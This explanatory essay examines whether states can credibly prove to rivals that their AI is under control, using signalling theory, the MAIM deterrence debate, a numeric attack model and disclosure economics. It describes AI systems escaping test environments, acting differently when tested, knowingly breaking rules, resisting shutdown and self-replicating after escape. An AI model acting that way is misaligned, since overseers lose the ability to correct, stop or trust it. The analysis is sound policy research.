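# Why states may want to show rivals that their AI is under control, and whether rivals can believe them

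## What does it mean for a state to show that its AI is under control?

States that build advanced AI usually hide what it can do, because a rival that learns a system's abilities can prepare against them or try to copy them. But a state may want its rivals to know that its engineers can direct its AI, correct it and switch it off. A rival that fears they can't might try to wreck the project.

Suppose two nuclear-armed states are each training large AI models. Intelligence officers in the first state learn that a model in the second recently escaped its test environment and reached outside networks, and that its developers are now training a stronger one. The officers do not know how the episode ended. One adviser proposes damaging the new data centre's cooling system before the training finishes. Officials in the second state want to conceal how good the new model is at finding software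 flaws, but they would like their rival to know that engineers stopped the earlier model within minutes and have since closed the route it used. Saying so may not convince the rival, because the officials would say the same thing if it were false.

A government in the first state's position has two separate fears. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a February 2026 essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr describes the fear that a rival with superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will subjugate everyone else, and the fear that superintelligence, once unleashed, will threaten all of humanity. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, similarly list being overtaken, war and loss of control as separate dangers. Evidence of control can ease the fear of runaway AI, but it does little to ease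 the fear of subjugation and may even increase it.

### Control, capability, alignment and restraint

Controllability is the degree to which the people responsible for an AI system can direct, correct and stop it. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a specification from two international standards bodies, defines it more narrowly, in engineering terms, as the property that lets a controller intervene in the system's functioning. Under this definition, the system must show its state to the controller well enough for the controller to act, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions.

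A controller can lose the ability to direct a system without losing the ability to observe it, or the reverse. ISO/IEC use the term "out of control state" for the first kind of failure, in which the system cannot receive or execute instructions, perhaps just because a connection has dropped. With current AI, the reliability of observation is also in doubt. Rendall and colleagues point out that frontier systems, the most capable of their day, can frequently tell when someone is testing them and sometimes adapt their behaviour, so what the controller sees in a test may differ from what the system does in use.

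One definition of loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared the definitions in use and found no agreed one. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of international research priorities, reserves the term for AI outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also covers a system that alters its safety constraints without authorisation. A government could truthfully say that it had never lost control of an AI under the Singapore Consensus definition, even if it had recorded cases that count under the bill's.

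Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, and possibly very expensive, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, up to and including human extinction. A foreign government considering sabotage presumably worries about the two more severe degrees, though deviations may be the only evidence it ever sees.

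Capability is what a system can do. A model that can break into a bank's computers is capable whether or not anyone can make it stop. But a more capable system is harder to control. Rendall and colleagues compare people trying to control a superintelligence determined to resist them to small children trying to control an adult. If that is right, proof of control over this year's model becomes outdated as its successors improve.

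Alignment concerns whether a system's goals match the ones people meant to give it. According to Rendall and colleagues, this is difficult partly because training rewards a system for what it does and leaves its reasons largely unknown, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. A badly aligned system can still be under control if its operators notice the problem and shut it down, while a system with admirable values might resist a shutdown that it judged harmful. Rendall and colleagues also expect states to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's, and a rival would find little reassurance in hearing that a model shares the outlook of the government that ordered it.

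Restraint is a state's choice not to use powerful AI to threaten another state's survival. The term comes from *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which examines how the United States could convince adversaries that it would hold back even with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that the state holding it could impose its will on all others. Restraint is different from control, which is about whether the AI does what the government wants.

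Showing restraint and showing control can conflict. Patell and Guest consider a guarantee in which an AI would refuse to help design certain weapons even if its operator asked. That would be good evidence of restraint, but it would take away some of the operator's power to direct the system. They see the same problem in a more ambitious scheme to lock such refusals into every later generation of AI, because it would suppress the ability to modify a system's goals, which many researchers think is necessary for preventing accidents. A measure that shows restraint therefore does not necessarily show control, and an argument about one needs checking before anyone applies it to the other.

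### Senders, rivals and signals

Reassurance means words or acts meant to convince a rival that it faces less danger than it fears. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) contrasts it with bargaining over a disputed asset, where states exaggerate their differences to win concessions. A state offering reassurance is instead tempted to look more harmless than it is. The sender is the state that gives the assurance, here the one whose model escaped. The rival is the state that decides whether to believe it and whether to attack.

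Such an attack would be preventive action, meaning sabotage, cyberattack or military force used now to stop a danger expected later. Damaging the cooling system is one example. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) treat the threat of mutual sabotage as a form of deterrence. They add the examples of poisoning training data and corrupting model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). They note that training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, which makes sabotage harder to recognize.

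In signalling theory, the sender's "type" is the hidden fact that the rival wants to know. For Yoder and for Patell and Guest, that fact is about goals, such as whether a friendly-sounding government is actually aggressive. When the hidden fact is about control, one type of sender can shut its AI down and another type cannot. In the usual signalling models, the sender knows its own type, but a government may not know whether its AI is under control, especially if the system behaves differently when tested. The government can therefore give an assurance that is sincere but wrong.

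Cheap talk is a statement that a sender can make without losing anything, whether or not it is true. Patell and Guest call private diplomatic assurances a canonical example, such as one foreign minister privately telling another that a new model is safe. A costly signal is an act whose potential loss to the sender helps a rival tell one type of sender from another. The loss has to fall on the dishonest sender, as Yoder stresses, and need not fall on the honest one. For example, a government might invite foreign diplomats to choose the hour at which its engineers will switch off its largest model. If the switch works, the government loses an afternoon of computing, but if it doesn't, the government risks a public failure in front of the diplomats it wanted to reassure.

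If only governments with a working switch would send that invitation, the two types of government separate, and a rival can infer from the invitation alone that the sender's switch works. The types pool when both issue the same reassuring press release, because the rival can't use it to distinguish them.

Voluntary disclosure is the release of safety evidence that no law or agreement requires, such as a developer's records of its own failed shutdown tests. What counts as voluntary therefore depends on the law in force. According to Stix and colleagues, California's Senate Bill 53 already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control, so only details beyond the required report are voluntary there.

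### What could count as evidence

The most obvious way for a state to show that its AI is under control is to present test results. ISO/IEC hold that the effectiveness of control can be tested, and their specification includes procedures for doing so. One such test is a shutdown drill on a running system, which could record whether the model accepted the instruction, how long it took to stop, and what else broke.

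Incident records and outside reviews show how AI systems behave outside planned tests. After a hacking incident involving AI agents at OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR, an independent evaluator, published its own investigation, both in August 2026. Rendall and colleagues cite these documents among their evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them. Publishing such reports is a risky way to reassure others, because a reader can take the same report as proof of candour or as proof that the controls failed. A common scale of severity might help a little, by giving governments the same measure to use even when they disagree about an incident. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers one, on which level 5 means that control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised and corrective measures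 no longer work.

A rival would have to believe both that the AI systems it knows about are under control and that the state has no highly capable systems that the rival doesn't know about. This division comes from Patell and Guest, who write about AI that could threaten other states, but it applies to control with little change.

For the known systems, the sender produced the evidence, choosing which tests to run and which results to release. It has a legitimate reason to keep the rest secret, since details of how a model works can help a rival build a better one. The evidence can also quickly become outdated. Patell and Guest note that anyone who has a model's weights can easily undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. A rival would therefore need to know both that the model behaved well when tested and that nobody has altered it since.

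Undisclosed systems are an even harder problem, because perfect records for five announced models can't show whether there is a sixth in a secret data centre. Ruling that out might mean tracking large amounts of computing hardware across the whole country, which few governments would welcome. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, suggests a modest first step in which rivals exchange the locations of their major data centres and regular updates on what their internal systems can do. This would help each side judge whether the other was nearing something dangerous, but both would have to give up some secrecy about their capabilities, and each would still be relying on the other's own reports.

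### Why companies matter

Private companies build most frontier systems, so their staff run the tests, hold the off switches and write the incident reports. Patell and Guest give three reasons why this is less of a problem than it seems for the question of what states can prove to each other. First, the US government buys AI from these firms for military use, and has made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. Second, the ties between the government and these firms may grow closer. Third, foreign governments may believe the ties are already close, whether or not they are.

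There is some evidence for the last of these. Patell and Guest report that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a London laboratory with an American parent company, as an extension of US state power. They cite Xiao's 2025 Columbia University doctoral dissertation, *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*. Xiao collected more than 11,000 Chinese military publications and found that the People's Liberation Army published significantly more on military AI after DeepMind released AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go, in 2016. Xiao estimated this effect with the synthetic control method, which uses comparable cases unaffected by an event to approximate what would have happened without it.

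This is good evidence about how one military interpreted a display of capability. It is less clear whether that military would credit the US government for a company's good safety record. It might blame the government for the company's failures and dismiss the company's successes as publicity.

*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warned that companies' interests may diverge from those of their home state and that not all signals are intentional. For example, a developer that publishes an embarrassing incident report to keep its customers' trust may also be informing a foreign defence ministry without having thought about it.

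### Where the idea comes from

The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed during the Cold War that a threat to shoot unless someone stops works only if it carries a promise not to shoot once they do. Otherwise, as Yoder explains, the other side gains nothing by giving way. Cold War governments also used confidence-building measures. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes these from arms control proper because they reduce risk through transparency and cooperation, without agreed limits on weapons. Later theorists, including Andrew Kydd and Charles Glaser, worked out how a state might show peaceful aims through what it builds and what it gives up. Yoder argues that this literature was too hopeful, because many of the signals it recommends also leave honest states more exposed.

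CSET applied the idea of costly signals to AI in 2023. Its examples included public promises to test models and heavy spending on test facilities. Several works on restraint followed in early 2026, including Mazarr's essay, a paper by Patell and Guest, and *AI and Grand Strategy* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Patell and Guest's formal results on whether promises of restraint can be believed are mixed. *AI and Grand Strategy* counts the private developers of AI models among the players in great-power strategy.

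Few studies directly address how a state could show that it controls its AI. The 2023 brief was about revealing and assessing intentions, and the 2026 papers are mostly about whether a powerful state would hold back. Some of their reasoning should still apply, because a government with little control over its AI has as much reason to claim control as a hostile government has to claim good intentions.

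## When would showing control make a rival less likely to attack?

Proof that a state controls its AI would make a rival less likely to attack if the rival fears a runaway system, but not if it fears domination. Suppose that the officials whose model escaped its test environment could prove that their engineers can now stop any model within minutes. An adviser to the rival who wanted to damage the new data centre to prevent another escape would lose the main reason for doing so. An adviser who wanted to damage it for fear of domination would still have that reason, because the proof would show only that the state has a weapon that works.

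Whether proof that the AI is under control prevents an attack depends on which fear motivates the rival. It also depends on whether the rival would seriously consider attacking at all, and several researchers doubt that it would.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, sets out the best-known theory of how states will treat each other's AI projects. It argues that a state racing toward superintelligence endangers its rivals' survival if it loses control of the system, or if it keeps control and the system is powerful. Under this theory, either danger is enough to justify an attack, so rivals will disable the project before it succeeds, and a government that expects this has less reason to start. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. It argues that states are already in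 this situation, without any treaty, because AI projects are relatively easy to spy on and sabotage.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the attacks to come in steps. Intelligence agencies would begin by reading developers' messages and phones. Insiders or hackers would then covertly sabotage the training so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, a state might openly launch cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then fire missiles at data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. They think the missiles are probably unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could escape attack by moving its computers underground, since construction would take three to five times as long as usual and insiders could still reach the machines.

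Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out all the research on their own successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human pace. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year. They expect a state that ran a recursion at full speed to lose control by default, but they also think a recursion could give a state a lead that no rival could close. If a state proved that it could control a recursion, rivals would no longer have to fear a loss of control, but their fear of such a lead would be confirmed.

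MAIM leaves some room for reassurance. The threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections, and inspections can spare data centres that only run consumer services from attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which unarmed flights let each side see that the other was not hiding missile deployments. But the inspectors would mainly be checking whether a project was trying to build something destabilising, so a superintelligence project would fail the inspection even if it was well controlled.

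### A simple model of the decision

The hypothetical model below illustrates the trade-off with numbers. It is not a published result, and its values do not describe any real country.

Let p be the rival's estimate of the probability that the sender's AI is uncontrolled, and let L be the rival's loss if it is. With probability 1 − p the AI is under control, and then there is a chance d that the sender uses it to dominate the rival, who would lose D. If the rival does nothing, it expects to lose pL + (1 − p)dD. An attack works with probability s and, if it works, removes that whole expected loss. It costs c either way, counting retaliation and the risk of a wider war. The rival attacks if

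s[pL + (1 − p)dD] > c.

Take L = 100, D = 60, d = 0.2, s = 0.5 and c = 20. The fear of domination then contributes dD = 12, and the condition becomes 0.5[100p + 12(1 − p)] > 20. This holds when p exceeds 28/88, or about 0.32. A rival that puts p at 0.4 expects an attack to reduce its losses by 23.6, which exceeds c, so it attacks. If evidence of control brings p down to 0.2, the expected reduction falls to 14.8 and the rival does not attack, even though it still sees a one-in-five chance that the AI is uncontrolled.

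Now suppose the rival thinks that a sender in control of its AI would probably use it for domination, so that d = 0.8. Even if the rival is certain that the AI is under control (p = 0), attacking spares it a loss of 24 and causes it a loss of 20, so it attacks despite the proof of control. To prevent the attack, the sender would have to lower d, for instance by showing restraint, which takes different measures from proving control.

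Proof of control can prevent an attack only if c/s, the cost of an attack divided by its chance of success, lies between dD and L. In the original example, c/s is 40, which is between dD (12) and L (100). The table shows what happens when only one value changes.

| Change to the example | When the rival attacks | What proof of control can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | p above 0.32 | Prevent an attack |
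| Domination more likely (d = 0.5) | p above 0.14 | Prevent an attack, if the proof is strong |
| Domination very likely (d = 0.8) | Always | Nothing |
| Cheap attack (c = 5) | Always | Nothing |
| Expensive attack (c = 40) | p above 0.77 | Prevent an attack by a rival that is fairly sure control has failed |
| Attack unlikely to work (s = 0.15) | Never | Nothing, since there is no attack to prevent |

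A government may lose very little by sending hackers who leave no trace, and then even a modest fear of domination is reason enough to send them. If such an attack is also unlikely to work, the threshold reappears, at about 0.15 when c = 5 and s = 0.2. Still, proof of control seems likely to protect a data centre better against missiles than against covert sabotage, which MAIM's proponents expect to come first.

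Proof of control can make an attack more likely if dD exceeds L, because the rival would then rather face an uncontrolled AI than a controlled one. Suppose L is only 30, with D = 60, d = 0.8 and s = 0.5, and attacking would bring the rival losses of 21. At p = 0.4 the rival expects an attack to prevent losses of 20.4, so it holds back. At p = 0.2 it expects to prevent losses of 22.2, so it attacks. A rival might prefer an uncontrolled AI if it expected an accident to do most of its damage inside the sender's borders, or if it regarded subjugation as worse than any accident. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warns that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

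The model also assumes that evidence of control changes only p, not d, which may overstate how much the sender benefits. A rival that learns how reliably an AI obeys its makers may conclude that they are more likely to use it as a weapon. In the original example, if the evidence lowered p from 0.4 to 0.2 but raised d from 0.2 to 0.6, the expected saving from an attack would rise slightly, from 23.6 to 24.4, so the evidence would not make an attack less likely.

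Another simplification is the single value of s. Rendall and colleagues raise the possibility that an escaped AI could have spread copies of itself through the internet. Bombing the data centre where it began would then achieve little. They think people could stop a hostile AI only before it became superintelligent. So a rival that fears an escape has a reason to attack early, while there is still little evidence about control.

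### Would a rival attack at all?

As of December 2026, no state is publicly known to have attacked another's AI project to stop a danger it expected later. The closest event came in March 2026, when Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Data centres are evidently military targets now, but Iran struck these as part of its conflict with the United States, not to halt a dangerous training run. Covert sabotage is harder to rule out because training runs also fail for innocent reasons, so the lack of known cases is better evidence that no state has made such an attack with missiles than that none has done so by hacking.

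Without cases to study, researchers argue from nuclear history. *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, but the computer worm Stuxnet did damage Iran's nuclear facilities. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development. The comparison is a little too convenient, because the two leading AI powers have nuclear weapons to retaliate with and Iran did not.

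RAND has studied the question most directly. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, might tempt states into preventive war. They judged, from three scenarios, that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. They also thought a state was more likely to start a war to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. Burdette and others reached the same conclusions in a later RAND report, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

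Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter about AI research, quotes the later report's conditions for this estimate. The estimate depends mainly on the expected shift in the balance of power, how well different kinds of attack would work, what they would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The odds of an attack are highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and also expect the change to be fast and the first state's lead to last.

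These conditions describe a fear of domination. They concern D, d, s and c in the model, but not p, the chance that the AI is uncontrolled. RAND's low estimate is useful evidence against claims that war is inevitable, but it doesn't apply to a rival that mainly fears an accident. The finding about monopolies also implies that reassurance has limits. A leading state that attacks to keep its monopoly wants nobody else to have AGI, so learning that the other state's AI obeys its makers would hardly change its mind.

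Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives higher numbers. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence.) In his scenario, the United States leads and China must decide how to respond. Delaney puts the probability that China would expect to lose nearly all its power at about 70%. If it did, he puts the probability of attacks that delay American AI by at least six months at about 60%, and the probability that the United States would then back down at another 60%. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance of the whole sequence. The first two alone give a 42% chance of such attacks, which seems too high to call "low".

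Much of the gap probably comes from what each counts as an attack. Burdette and Demelash were estimating the probability of war, while Delaney also counts cyberattacks and hiring local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, which he thinks are much more likely than the violent options. His percentages are personal judgements, but they are still useful here because he treats the takeover of both countries by a misaligned AI as one of China's reasons for expecting to lose its power, and as no better for China than American domination. Evidence of control would weaken that reason but not the others.

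Some analysts doubt that a state would attack a rival's AI programme. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. They expect many policymakers, who have no experience of superintelligence, to dismiss it as science fiction. They also think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could end an AI programme. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which an attack would obviously be worth the risk. In February 2026 he saw little sign that either government was considering a preventive attack.

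But Rendall and colleagues do not rule it out. They point to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war, and suggest that leaders might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage. They think this especially likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. An AI race could also make a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to end in war. A data centre might then be attacked as part of that war. Delaney similarly argues that further strikes on AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish once the two countries were already fighting.

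Another argument is that racing itself gives rivals a reason to attack. If leaders believe that superintelligence would bring decisive power, they have a reason to race for it, but their rivals have an equally good reason to stop them first. A hurried project is also more likely to lose control of its AI. The argument concludes that leaders who hold this belief would be reckless to race. A government persuaded by this would want a verifiable agreement that nobody build superintelligence. An assurance that one side could build it safely would not address its concern.

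The threat of attack may not stop states from racing. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state which halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys, so it might as well continue and hope it isn't attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still push the state to use less risky methods and spend on defences. But if Rehman and colleagues are right, a racing state has a strong reason to look for ways to continue without provoking an attack, and one of the few available is to persuade its rival that its AI is under control.

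### Can a rival see what it is afraid of?

A government willing to attack still has to decide when. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that MAIM depends on intelligence that states will not have. Spies can track chips, computing power and data centres, but these are unreliable measures of progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model built with much less money and infrastructure than American developers were using. Progress may also come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to catch, or in many laboratories at once. Spying is also provocative, because an agent who can monitor a laboratory can usually steal from it too.

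Arnold describes two mistakes American officials could make. They might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service, conclude that it was surging ahead, and order sabotage. Or they might miss a real breakthrough and end up facing a superintelligence. The second mistake is so much worse that fear of making it could lead them to order sabotage when there was no breakthrough.

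His argument is about progress toward superintelligence, but it applies more strongly to control. Satellite photographs can show that a data centre is growing, but not whether the engineers inside can stop what they are training. A rival has to estimate p from leaked incidents, general beliefs about the technology and whatever the sender tells it, and could easily put p too high. A sender whose AI really is under control would then benefit from correcting the mistake, if the rival had any reason to believe the correction.

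Sarah Kreps thinks less uncertainty would make states safer. In her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, she argues that the long, ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous than AGI itself, and suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, considers speed dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety. If Kreps is right, evidence that a state controls its AI helps in almost any circumstances, but if Brundage is right, it may reassure rivals only until the next rushed release.

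Uncertainty may also protect the sender. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* (roughly, "Geopolitical risks in a race toward AGI") notes that leaders who do not know how large or how near the danger is might feel more pressure to attack, or might be unwilling to take a great risk over something so vague. In the second case, a sender that explains its systems in detail could make a hesitant rival more willing to attack.

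Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of Arnold's facts. They agree that poor visibility could drive states to attack early or by mistake, but they attribute this danger to the race to superintelligence and say that states would face it even without MAIM. They expect a recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to react. They also don't think deterrence needs an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that they would respond with nuclear force to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet rivals seem unwilling to test the limit. As a last resort, a state can use a small act of sabotage to signal that the other side has gone too far.

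This is a fair answer to the claim that MAIM cannot deter anyone, since vague threats often deter. It is much less useful to a state that hopes to avoid an attack by showing that its AI is under control. That state does not know whether its rival's threshold is 0.32 or 0.14, so it cannot tell how much evidence would be enough. If the rival uses small acts of sabotage as messages, the state may learn that its assurances have failed only when its chips start to break.

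### Which rivals would proof of control hold back?

A state has the most reason to show that its AI is under control when its rival fears an accident more than domination and could launch an attack that would probably work but would also harm the rival itself. Few real rivals fit this description exactly.

Evidence of control would reassure allies the most, because they have little fear of domination. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that even a state's friends would have good reason to be alarmed if it began an intelligence recursion, since a loss of control would threaten them too. Evidence of control would address most of that worry. But allies were never likely to bomb the data centre, so by reassuring them the state would probably gain political support, or at least face fewer demands to stop.

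Among states that might attack, a rival that trusts its own nuclear weapons is the one most likely to be swayed by proof of control. James Fearon, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI will not let one nuclear power safely disarm or invade another. The defender can use decoys, keep its command systems off the internet and find other ways to deliver its warheads, and the attacker cannot test its plan under real conditions. If the rival's leaders agree with Fearon, they should think domination unlikely, and accidents would make up more of what they fear. But nuclear weapons also make an open attack on another nuclear power very dangerous, so most of the time such a rival would not attack anyway. Proof of control would matter after something had gone visibly wrong, for instance in the days after a model escaped, when p might briefly be high enough to justify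 even such a dangerous strike.

A nuclear-armed state with a weak AI industry would be harder to reassure. Hendrycks and Khoja say that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. They think a country in that position might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging the leader's project or stealing its models. Their example is about intentions, but it also implies a limit to what showing control can do. If a government already expects the United States to use superintelligence against it, proof that the United States can control the system would do little to reassure it.

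All of this depends on what leaders believe, whether or not they are right, as Karl Mueller points out in his chapter of the same collection. He lists three ways to avert an attack. A state can protect its AI projects so that an attack would probably fail (lowering s in the model), threaten to retaliate (raising c), or offer reassurance and other inducements (lowering p or d). Threats work poorly against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish.

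Protection does not require the rival to believe anything about the AI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the AI ecosystem more resilient, and the RAND report that Clark quotes suggests dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres. If s falls far enough, the sender does not need to prove control. But a rival may see the fortifications as preparation for a bid for dominance, and Hendrycks and Khoja warn that heavy hardening could look like a drastic escalation. A state that hardened its data centres might then have to do more to reassure its rival.

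A rival may worry about neither danger because its leaders do not believe in superintelligence. Clark sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because informing leaders about powerful AI seems plainly right, but the leaders most convinced of its power are also the most likely to attack. A state that wants to show control faces a similar problem. To explain how well it has guarded against a runaway AI, it must tell its rival that a runaway AI is possible. If the rival had not thought much about this before, its estimate of p could rise.

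## Why would a state withhold good evidence of control, or hide failures?

A state may withhold good evidence that it controls its AI because the evidence would help rivals copy the system or attack it. A state whose controls have failed may keep quiet simply to hide the failure. A rival that hears nothing can't easily tell which kind of state it is facing.

### Why silence should be bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, separately considered a seller who knows how good a product is and a buyer who doesn't. The seller may keep quiet but can't lie, because the buyer can check anything the seller reveals. If revealing the product's quality is also free, every seller reveals it, except perhaps the one with the worst product, because buyers assume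 the worst of anyone who keeps quiet. Economists call this process unravelling.

Suppose, for example, that a state has records of shutdown drills on its largest models. The records are strong if the models stopped every time, middling if they sometimes stopped late, and weak if they sometimes failed to stop. A rival that saw the records would estimate the probability that the AI is uncontrolled at 0.04 if they were strong, 0.30 if middling and 0.50 if weak. Before seeing anything, it thinks the three grades are equally likely. As in the earlier model of the rival's decision, it attacks if its estimate is above 0.32. The state doesn't know that threshold and just wants the estimate to be as low as possible.

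If every sender keeps quiet, the rival's estimate is the average of the three, 0.28. A sender with strong records can lower it to 0.04 by publishing them, so it does. The rival then knows that a silent sender has middling or weak records, and raises its estimate for silent senders to 0.40. A sender with middling records would have stayed silent at 0.28, but it prefers 0.30 to 0.40, so it publishes too. Only senders with weak records are still silent, so the rival infers from their silence that their probability is 0.50, and attacks.

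The same reasoning applies to vague statements. Milgrom's buyer assumes the worst that a true but imprecise claim allows. A government that says its models stopped in "more than half" of the drills should expect its rival to assume they stopped in barely more than half.

### Why states keep quiet anyway

In practice, states don't always publish their shutdown records, even when these are better than the worst. One reason is that publishing has disadvantages. Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) added a cost of publishing to the theory, such as the profit a company loses when its figures help its competitors. Managers then publish only news that is good enough to justify the cost, and investors can't tell whether a silent company has bad news or fairly good news that wasn't worth publishing.

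Suppose that publishing the drill records hurts the sender as much as a rise of 0.15 in the rival's estimate. A sender with strong records still publishes, because 0.04 + 0.15 is only 0.19. A sender with middling records keeps quiet, because publishing would leave it at 0.45, which is worse than the 0.40 it gets by staying silent. The rival then attacks a state that it would have left alone if it had seen the records. If the harm from publishing rises to 0.40, nobody publishes, so the rival can infer nothing from silence and its estimate returns to 0.28.

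Publishing evidence of control probably becomes riskier as AI systems become more capable, because records about the newest model could help a competitor much more than records about an old one. States are therefore least likely to release evidence about their newest models, which is the evidence rivals most want.

A sender may also have nothing to release. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Ronald Dye assumed that investors do not know whether a manager has any news, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news. Suppose that 70% of senders have no drill records, and that having records is unrelated to how well a sender controls its AI. Senders with strong or middling records publish them. Those with weak records stay silent, and the rival cannot distinguish them from the many that have none. The rival's estimate for a silent sender is about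 0.31, just below the threshold, so the badly controlled state escapes attack.

A government that shows no evidence of control can plausibly say it has none, because tests of AI control are still unreliable and even an honest government might have no results that its own engineers trust. But this excuse also gives governments a reason to stay ignorant. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite's *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985) shows that a law forcing sellers to publish all their test results can lead them not to test. A government has a stronger reason to test than most sellers do, since it needs to know whether its AI will stop when told to. However, it could leave the most embarrassing tests to a contractor and not ask for the results.

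Unravelling also requires that the rival can check the evidence. A foreign ministry can't check a spreadsheet of drill results that the sender typed itself, so a sender with weak records can send one that looks as good as a strong sender's. The rival's estimate then stays at 0.28 whatever the sender claims. Failures can be easier to check than successes. If an AI breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital may have logs of the intrusion, but nobody outside the sending state has a log of the times the AI stopped when its operators told it to.

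### What a state gives away

The losses from disclosure in these examples can take several forms. Evidence of control can reveal what a system can do, because a state that wants credit for catching an AI during an escape has to describe the escape. It can also reveal methods that would help a competitor train a better model. And it can help a saboteur by revealing which staff can order a shutdown, how the order reaches the machines and what could block it.

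The last of these can cancel the benefit of the evidence. In the original example from the earlier model, the rival expects an attack to prevent losses of 23.6 and cause it losses of 20. Suppose the sender's explanation of its shutdown system lowers the rival's estimate from 0.4 to 0.2, but also raises an attack's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8. The rival then expects an attack to prevent losses of about 23.7, so it still attacks.

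Arms control negotiators face the same difficulty. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that an arms agreement needs enough monitoring to show that each side is complying, but not so much that it endangers the side being inspected. Often no level of monitoring meets both conditions. In Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, one of their cases, inspectors who could establish that Saddam Hussein had no forbidden weapons could also learn a great deal about the forces that protected him. American and British aircraft bombed some of those forces' sites in December 1998. Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in the great-power arms races between the world wars and in the Cold War.

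Their theory is about arms limits agreed by both sides, whereas a state showing control may be acting alone and can choose what to reveal. That choice makes disclosure safer for the state but less informative for its rival. Informing a rival without giving away too much also seems harder with AI than with missiles. When the superpowers froze their numbers of missile launchers in 1972, they could count each other's silos by satellite, without site visits, but control of an AI involves nothing similar that a rival could count.

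*Dual Use Deception* (2023), a later article by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, suggests that monitoring is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and when it is spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. Both are true of AI. An inspector who wanted to see every system that runs on a large model might have to visit civilian agencies, such as the tax office, as well as military ones.

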